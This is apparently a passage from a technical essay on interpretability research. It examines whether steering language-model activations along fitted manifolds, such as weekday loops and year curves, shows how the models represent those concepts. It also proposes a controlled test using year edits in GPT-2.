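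The unlabelled features were useful even though Gurnee and colleagues didn't steer with them. Before looking at these features, they had tried probing and patching and made little progress, because their probes targeted quantities that the model didn't represent cleanly. A probe can also predict a quantity well without revealing the geometry of its representation. A linear probe predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, although the model represents the count as a twisting curve in six dimensions.

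### How an intervention can mislead

An edit can change the output through a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in 2023 for interventions that replace part of an activation. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $(x, y)$. $x$ is 1 for Monday and −1 for Friday, but later layers ignore it. Later layers would respond to a change in $y$, but $y$ is always 0 on ordinary prompts. The model must therefore get the day from somewhere else.

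Now suppose a researcher replaces only the component along the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, copying Friday's value into a Monday prompt. Monday's activation is $(1, 0)$ and Friday's is $(-1, 0)$, so the result is

$$(1,0) - \sqrt2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1) = (0,-1).$$

The edit changes the output because it also changes the second coordinate, which activates a dormant pathway. This makes the diagonal falsely appear to be a weekday direction that controls behaviour. Copying both coordinates instead gives $(-1, 0)$, which has no effect. It is therefore a warning sign if an effect disappears when the researcher replaces a larger subspace.

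Researchers dispute how often this happens. Wu, Geiger and others replied that explanations most researchers would accept can also meet the definition of an illusion. The danger is probably greatest when researchers search for the subspace that changes the output most. In the example, such a search could return the diagonal, whereas PCA would return the first coordinate, the only one that varies. Discovering the manifold first has a modest advantage, because SAEs and bilinear autoencoders, like PCA, are fitted to ordinary activations and not to the success of an edit.

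With a nonlinear map, steering can succeed even if the model doesn't use the proposed manifold. Suppose a map assigns seven stored activations, one for each day of the week, to points on a circle, and its inverse looks up the stored activation for each point. Setting the position to Thursday then inserts a real Thursday activation, so the model will answer as if the day were Thursday. This would work even if the seven activations were arranged at random, so it isn't evidence that the model represents the days on a circle. Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that unrestricted nonlinear maps can make almost any causal account fit a network.

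Fitting the map to ordinary activations and keeping it simple limits that freedom. Wurgaft and colleagues fit their spline through averages of ordinary activations and don't adjust it to make the interventions succeed. But a spline with a knot at every weekday can pass through the seven averages in any order. The helix is much more constrained, since nine functions have to describe 100 numbers. Scrambling the numbers therefore destroys the helix, but the same control would be much weaker for a weekday spline.

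Edits can also produce activations that the model never reaches by itself, a concern that Grant and colleagues raise about causal interventions in general. The result of such an edit may reflect how the network behaves when damaged. Staying on a fitted curve doesn't remove this risk, because the researcher has observed activations at only some points and interpolated the rest.

### What lies between two weekdays

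Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this directly on the weekday loop. They fitted a spline through the seven centroids, as Wurgaft and colleagues had, but used it at layer 2 instead of layer 28. In sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", they added the difference between two points on the curve to the day token's activation, then observed the effect at the end of the sentence.

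Equal steps around the loop had very unequal effects in Llama 3.1 8B. The output barely changed while the activation was near a weekday, then changed rapidly as it crossed to the next one. Steering at layer 28 gave the smooth changes that Wurgaft and colleagues reported. That layer is so close to the output that a blend of two activations translates fairly directly into a blend of two sets of scores. Smooth changes there are therefore weak evidence that the positions in between represent anything in the model.

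Gupta and colleagues also measured how strongly small changes in any direction at layer 2 affect the activation at layer 28, using the square root of the sum of all the squared derivatives. This sensitivity had seven minima around the loop, one at each weekday, and the low values extended inwards and outwards from the loop like spokes. Earlier work had found that models tend to be less sensitive near activations that occur naturally, so the pattern suggests seven separate states, with activations between them that rarely occur naturally. That link is not fully established, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the conclusion. The seven weekday tokens explain part of the pattern, but a weaker version remained when the researchers excluded those tokens from the output.

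They next considered whether the intermediate positions might represent the time of day, since Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" moves the activation towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced this movement with clock times, but it never exceeded 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activation about as far.

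In prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", steering halfway to the next day along the weekday loop also changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving the same distance along a direction outside the loop, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. Llama does represent the time at the weekday token, but mostly outside the weekday loop.

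Another candidate is uncertainty between days. This was tested with prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". As the two days became equally likely, the activations moved 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre but stayed in line with one of the days instead of moving round towards the other.

Ordinary text did not fill the gaps either. In nearly 33,000 web excerpts that ended in a weekday, activations for the same day were scattered by about 0.65 of the loop's radius. Gupta and colleagues then swapped the other six days into each excerpt and found that the excerpt shifted all seven activations in mostly the same way. Subtracting this shared shift reduced the scatter to 0.23 of the radius and left seven distinct clusters.

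These findings are consistent with the weekday edits that worked, because the model distinguishes the seven positions and moving from one to another changes its answers. But there is no support for the idea that a user could set the day to a point halfway between two weekdays. When Engels and colleagues placed Mistral's activations at points from the centre out to twice the circle's radius, the answer depended mainly on the angle and less on the distance from the centre. A user who wants a different day may therefore not have to stay on the circle, as long as the angle is right.

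Gupta and colleagues tested only weekdays, which have seven discrete values, whereas a quantity such as colour or temperature might well have values all along its curve. They also cite Feucht and colleagues' finding that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle and still do arithmetic on that concept by other means, so researchers have to test separately for each task whether the model uses the circle.

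### A good label is not a causal effect

If a person or program reviews thousands of discovered manifolds, most will have labels based on the texts that activate them. Several audits in 2026 found that, for ordinary SAE features, such evidence is a poor predictor of what an intervention will do.

A feature whose activity correlates with a model's answers may have little effect on them. In an example from *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026), Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method had ranked features by how strongly their activity correlated with the model's answers. Ablating the top feature barely changed the probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but their overall results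 also support the point. Across four model and SAE pairs, they predicted whether ablating a feature would raise or lower the output. Predictions from the model's gradient got the sign right in 91 to 97 per cent of the cases with any effect. Predictions from a linear probe, which used only the correlation between activity and output, got it right in 17 to 35 per cent. The probe did worse than guessing presumably in part because it read only the last token and predicted no change for features that were active earlier.

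They also prove that activations and outputs on ordinary prompts can't settle the question in general. Suppose every observed activation has the form $(x, 0)$. The functions $F(x, y) = x$ and $F(x, y) = x + 5y$ then give the same output on all the data, but different outputs after any edit that changes $y$. This situation is common in practice. Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, whose differences span at most ten dimensions, and a typical steering edit lay almost entirely outside those dimensions. Likewise, a manifold's shape describes where the activations lie, but a researcher needs the model's later layers to learn what moving along it would do.

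A feature with a clear causal effect may not have the same effect in every context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual features from Gemma 2 2B, each in many contexts, and compared the resulting changes in the logits. Few features produced a consistent direction of change. The effects of features tied to stored facts, such as a city's country, more often varied within a few dimensions, while the effects of features used for copying or rule-following scattered widely.

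A working intermediate quantity should produce some of this variation. For example, changing the starting day to Friday should favour "Saturday" when the question asks for one day later and "Sunday" when it asks for two. A coordinate on a manifold could therefore affect the logits very differently in different prompts and still work correctly. A test should compare the effect with the answer that the new value implies in each prompt, not with a fixed direction in the output.

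A label can also fail as the steering strength changes, which a test at a single strength would miss. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) studied a feature in Qwen3 1.7B that was most active when the model disclaimed being a person. When asked about itself, the unsteered model gave such disclaimers 87.5 per cent of the time. At medium strength, the model switched to a contemplative, philosophical voice, although only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. At high strength, the disclaimers vanished, even though the label would predict more of them.

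Matching geometry does not guarantee that a manifold drives behaviour either. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy model whose true features were known. In a badly trained SAE, 17 of 22 true features had a dictionary entry that pointed in almost exactly the right direction (ignoring its sign) but never became active when the feature was present. In a well-trained SAE, this was true of only 2 of 22. A small check on GPT-2 found one such case among seven matched features. These numbers come mostly from an easy artificial setting, but they are relevant to Modell and colleagues' conjecture that an SAE's decoder directions will trace a manifold, because the directions could trace it without the corresponding features being active along it.

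Bal's toy model also shows how ablation and steering can give different results. Suppose two true features point in opposite directions, and an SAE feature's decoder direction lies along that line, but the SAE feature is active for only one of them. Ablating the SAE feature has no effect when the other true feature is present, but adding a negative multiple of the decoder direction still steers towards that other feature. An ablation that has no effect therefore doesn't prove that a direction is useless for control.

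### A test on years

The representation of twentieth-century years that Engels and colleagues isolated in GPT-2 small with an SAE would be a good subject for a fuller test. The interventions they describe cover weekdays and months, not years. Years also have many more values than weekdays, so a researcher can leave out a stretch of the curve and still know what the model should do there.

The test needs a task in which the model uses the year, such as completing "The war began in 1937 and ended in", where the next token should usually be a later year. The researcher should first confirm that the unedited model gives sensible answers. If it fails, as GPT-2 does on weekday questions, the rest of the test is uninformative. GPT-2 can at least compare numbers, and Engels and colleagues cite work by Hanna and colleagues that explains how. Hanna and colleagues also found a U-shaped arrangement of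 numbers with no causal role, which is a good reason to test whether the year curve has one.

#### Fixing the coordinate

The researcher should choose the subspace, the curve $s(u)$ and the layer before seeing any results on the test prompts. The SAE supplies the subspace, and the researcher needs labelled years to find where each year lies in it. To count as a discovery about the model, the curve should also predict where unseen years lie.

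A test that leaves out only a few years can't distinguish a curve from a chain of short straight lines. Suppose, as a simplification, that 100 years are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, so that neighbours are 0.063 apart. If one year is missing, the midpoint of a straight line across the gap lies 0.002 from the circle. With ten consecutive years missing, it lies 0.059 away, about the distance between neighbouring years, and with 30 missing, it lies 0.44 away. Recent years are further apart on the real curve, so the gap should be chosen by its length along the curve and not just by the number of years.

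Kantamneni and Tegmark come closest to meeting this requirement, since their helix worked on numbers they had left out of the fit. Gupta and colleagues fitted the weekday plane to one third of their web excerpts and examined the rest, but the fit included every weekday.

#### Setting the year

The next step is to change the year in the 1937 sentence to, say, 1945, by adding $s(1945) - s(1937)$ to the activation at the year's token. This edit keeps whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Replacing the activation with one decoded from the SAE would mix the effect of changing the year with that of the reconstruction error. Hoang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing two reconstructions.

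The model's own response to the same sentence with 1945 written in it provides the prediction. If $p_{37}$ and $p_{45}$ are the ordinary output distributions for the two sentences, $p'$ is the distribution after the edit, and $D$ is a distance such as Hellinger distance, a suitable score is

$$R = 1 - \frac{D(p', p_{45})}{D(p_{37}, p_{45})}.$$

A score of 1 means the edit had the same effect as rewriting the year, and 0 means the output came no closer to the prediction. This is stricter than checking whether one answer became more likely, because it also penalises side effects on every other token.

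The edit should come at an early or middle layer, where the model still has to use the year. The experiments on weekdays and numbers met this condition, and so did the change to the character count. Most of the experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues did not, because they changed the answer near the output. A researcher can screen for promising curves more cheaply with the model's gradient. If $F$ is the logit of a later year, its rate of change along the curve is

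$$\frac{d}{du}F(s(u)) = \nabla F(s(u)) \cdot s'(u),$$

which takes one backward pass per prompt. The accuracy of gradient predictions in the audit by Guo and colleagues suggests that this would be a better screen than a label, though it predicts only small moves.

#### Removing it and watching everything else

To test whether the model depends on the coordinate, the researcher replaces the part of the activation in the year subspace with its average over all years. The model should then give the same spread of answers whether the starting year is 1937 or 1965. Gurnee and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark both ran similar ablations. If nothing changes, the subspace may be irrelevant, or the model may have another copy of the year. Engels and colleagues averaged out the rest of the activation in their edits because they were worried about such copies.

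The edit should also leave unrelated facts alone. If the passage says that the war took place in Spain, the model should still say so after the year is changed. The best published example comes from work on line breaks, where ablating the count subspace had little effect on other tokens. The weekday and number experiments scored only the answer, so they can't show whether the edit caused damage elsewhere.

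The usual fluency checks may not be enough for longer texts. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that standard detectors for loops and abnormal length flagged no degraded outputs at settings where the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. A test on years should therefore compare the vocabulary of steered and unsteered text, and a person should read some of the outputs.

#### Rival moves

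Any large change to a model's activations disturbs the model, so the researcher needs to compare the move along the curve with other moves of the same length. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three SAE features together and found that 7 of 72 outputs contained placeholder text instead of content. Random directions that changed the activation's length and angle by matching amounts produced it in 6 of 2,400. The random directions also reduced the variety of words by about a third, but the comparison shows that the size of the edit alone does not explain the placeholder text. Gupta and colleagues used a similar control by matching the lengths of their three moves.

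Fitting a curve to the years in scrambled order tests whether the order matters. On the fitted years, this test works only if the curve has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are years, as the helix does. A spline that passes through every year's centroid would score well on those years in any order, but a scrambled spline should fail on years left out of the fit.

Comparing the curve with a straight line across the gap tests whether the curve's bend helps. If 1930 to 1959 are missing, the line runs from 1929 to 1960, and the researcher checks whether its midpoint produces the outputs expected for the mid-1940s. The researcher should tune the line as freely as the curve, including its length.

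The last comparison uses real activations from the missing years. The researcher runs the model on a 1945 sentence and copies everything in the year subspace into the 1937 sentence, without using a curve. If this does as well as the curve at every year in the gap, the subspace carries the year, and someone with examples could get the same control by copying from them. The result would not show that the curvature matters. Evidence for that has to come from the straight line failing at the same years.

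The following table shows how the results might combine. The scores are invented values of $R$ for years in the gap.

| Copying the whole subspace | Curve | Straight line | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | The subspace carries the year, and the bend makes no difference |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | The bend matters, and the curve captures it |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | The subspace is right, but the curve is wrong |
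| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | The curve's edit works by an unnatural route |

None of the three interventions on weekdays, numbers and character counts includes this full comparison. For addition, the helix did better than nine principal components, but those components span a different subspace from the helix. Gurnee and colleagues copied averages for individual counts within a flat subspace, which gives strong evidence for the subspace but doesn't test whether the curve has an advantage. Wurgaft and colleagues compared the curve with a straight line, but they used centroids for all the values in between and replaced different amounts of the activation.

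A good score on the year test would still justify only a limited claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish between showing that a concept can be read from activations, showing that an edit changes behaviour on the tested prompts, and showing what would have happened in a particular case under a different edit. The year test could provide the second kind of evidence, by showing that changing the year coordinate changes how GPT-2 completes sentences about wars. The model might handle birth dates or prices differently, so each new use would need its own check.
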